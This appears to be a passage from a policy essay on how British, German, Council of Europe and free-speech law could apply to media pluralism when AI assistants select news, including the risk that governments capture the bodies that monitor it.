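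The German media concentration commission applied the new Article 22 criteria alongside national law, before it was required to, when the Italian group Media for Europe took over the broadcaster ProSiebenSat.1. It found the takeover harmless because ProSiebenSat.1's position in the German market would hardly change. That reasoning would be too narrow for a model provider, because a new owner could immediately rewrite the system prompt even if the provider's market share stayed the same.

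Britain relies more on ministers. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the culture secretary can intervene in a merger to protect the range of views in news media or the number of people who control media companies. The current culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, considered doing so over Paramount's $110 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery. IBC reports that she could also add a new public-interest ground, because lawmakers wrote the existing ones when most people watched scheduled television. On 5 August 2026 her department, DCMS, announced in *Proposed acquisition of Warner Bros Discovery by Paramount Skydance Corporation* (2026) that it would not intervene. In *Anticipated acquisition by Paramount Skydance Corporation of Warner Bros. Discovery, Inc* (2026), the competition authority (CMA) separately found no realistic prospect that the deal would substantially reduce competition.

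A minister could extend the law to AI mergers by adding grounds for intervention, which would be faster than the German states amending a treaty. But that minister may depend on one of the companies for favourable coverage. Britain's competition authority has separate powers over dominant digital companies. In October 2025 it used them to designate Google's search business, including AI Overviews but not, at that stage, the Gemini assistant. These powers are meant to protect competition and consumers, so any benefit to pluralism would be a side effect.

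### Drafts and adopted texts at the Council of Europe

The Council of Europe, which has 46 member states, produced several documents of differing status on media pluralism in 2026. Grippo's report contains a draft resolution and a draft recommendation, dated 7 September, for the Parliamentary Assembly to vote on. Neither would bind governments, even if adopted. The draft resolution warns that virtual assistants could become gatekeepers to audiovisual content, and asks governments to check whether their ownership rules can apply to new media services and online platforms. The draft recommendation proposes a public, Europe-wide database of media ownership.

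*Safeguarding media pluralism in the online environment* (Brogi and Albanesi, 2026) is a background study for an expert committee that will work through 2027, and is not official policy. The Assembly has adopted Resolution 2654 on AI and copyright, which may affect whether publishers get paid but is not mainly about pluralism. The most important adopted standard is still a 2018 recommendation on pluralism and ownership transparency, which predates ChatGPT.

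Judgments of the European Court of Human Rights bind the states involved. Brogi and Albanesi cite *Google v Russia* (2025), in which the Court said that internet companies have duties of care when they curate content, including through algorithms. These duties can grow with the reach of the content they spread. A company whose assistant selects news for millions of people seems to fit that description, though the case was not about an assistant.

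### When the monitor is captured

Any power to protect pluralism also gives its holder power over what people read. A government could require assistants to cite "diverse" or "reliable" sources, then define those words to favor its allies without naming any newspaper.

Suppose a regulator requires an assistant's citations to be at least as diverse as 15 equally cited sources. Assistant A cites 20 newspapers equally often, but 12 of them belong to a foundation close to the government. Assistant B cites only the other eight equally often, and they all have different owners. If the regulator counts titles, A scores 20 and passes, while B scores 8 and fails. If it counts owners, A's score falls to 2.6, while B's stays at 8. The government could use the title count, which looks neutral, to penalise the assistant that relied on the independent press.

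In Hungary, the competition authority had to follow the Media Council's opinion on media mergers. The governing party, Fidesz, had nominated the council's members, so a stronger plurality test would have given the party more power over those mergers. The Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom itself warns that countries can use national merger rules to protect interests other than pluralism.

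Companies may also offer favours to get a merger approved. MacroLab (2026), a research group in San Diego, describes how Paramount, while seeking approval for its merger with Skydance, made promises to the US communications regulator, including one to appoint an ombudsman to hear complaints of bias at CBS News. A government that disliked CBS's reporting would want such an ombudsman, though an honest regulator might as well.

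Data access also creates a danger because conversation logs can reveal who asked about an opposition party or a protest. Auditors usually need only totals, such as the number of times an assistant cited a newspaper, so the safest rule is to give governments no access to individual conversations.

These are good reasons to limit a monitor's powers, but weaker reasons not to measure at all. Orbán's government captured much of the press without a pluralism index, and independent measurements helped outsiders document how. The danger grows when the same body chooses the measure, collects the data and orders changes to the assistants' answers. A government gains much less from capturing a monitor that can only publish its findings.

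### Proposed guarantees

The EMFA's preamble says that a specialised academic body should carry out the yearly monitoring independently, with researchers from the member states. But the Commission develops the indicators, in consultation with the Board. Publishing the questions, answers and source classifications would let critics recalculate the results by title or by owner.

Article 21 requires national measures that affect media pluralism or editorial independence to be reasoned, proportionate and non-discriminatory. Media companies can appeal to an independent body. Grippo's draft resolution calls for similar rights of appeal, and for regulators that have enough money and staff and are independent in practice as well as on paper.

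Most of these protections were written for the press. Article 4 forbids governments from influencing the editorial decisions of "media service providers", meaning companies with editorial responsibility for programmes or press publications. A model provider probably doesn't qualify, so a government might not break this rule by telling OpenAI to leave a story out of ChatGPT's answers, even though it would by telling a newspaper to drop the same story. Extending the ban on interference to assistants would be at least as useful as adding another power to inspect them.

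### What free-speech law would forbid

American courts would probably strike down a law that required assistants to show a balanced range of views. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right of reply in newspapers. In *Moody v NetChoice* (2024), the Court said that a state may not interfere with private speech to impose its own idea of ideological balance. It is less clear that an assistant's answers count as its provider's speech, but a provider would argue that they do.

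Courts can block even reporting duties. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X against a California law that required social networks to report how they moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A duty to report how an assistant treats political viewpoints might fail for similar reasons. Competition law and ordinary financial disclosure are less vulnerable to such challenges, and universities and newspapers remain free to test assistants and publish what they find.

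European human rights law gives governments more room. The European Court of Human Rights accepts both internal and external pluralism as legitimate reasons to restrict speech, but the restriction must be proportionate. In *NIT v Moldova*, it accepted that a channel could lose its licence after the regulator had imposed gradually escalating sanctions and followed a fair procedure. The channel could also still publish online. A regulator that wanted to act against a one-sided assistant would have to start with milder measures, such as requiring it to disclose its sources. A complete ban would be much harder to justify, because users would have no other way to reach the assistant.
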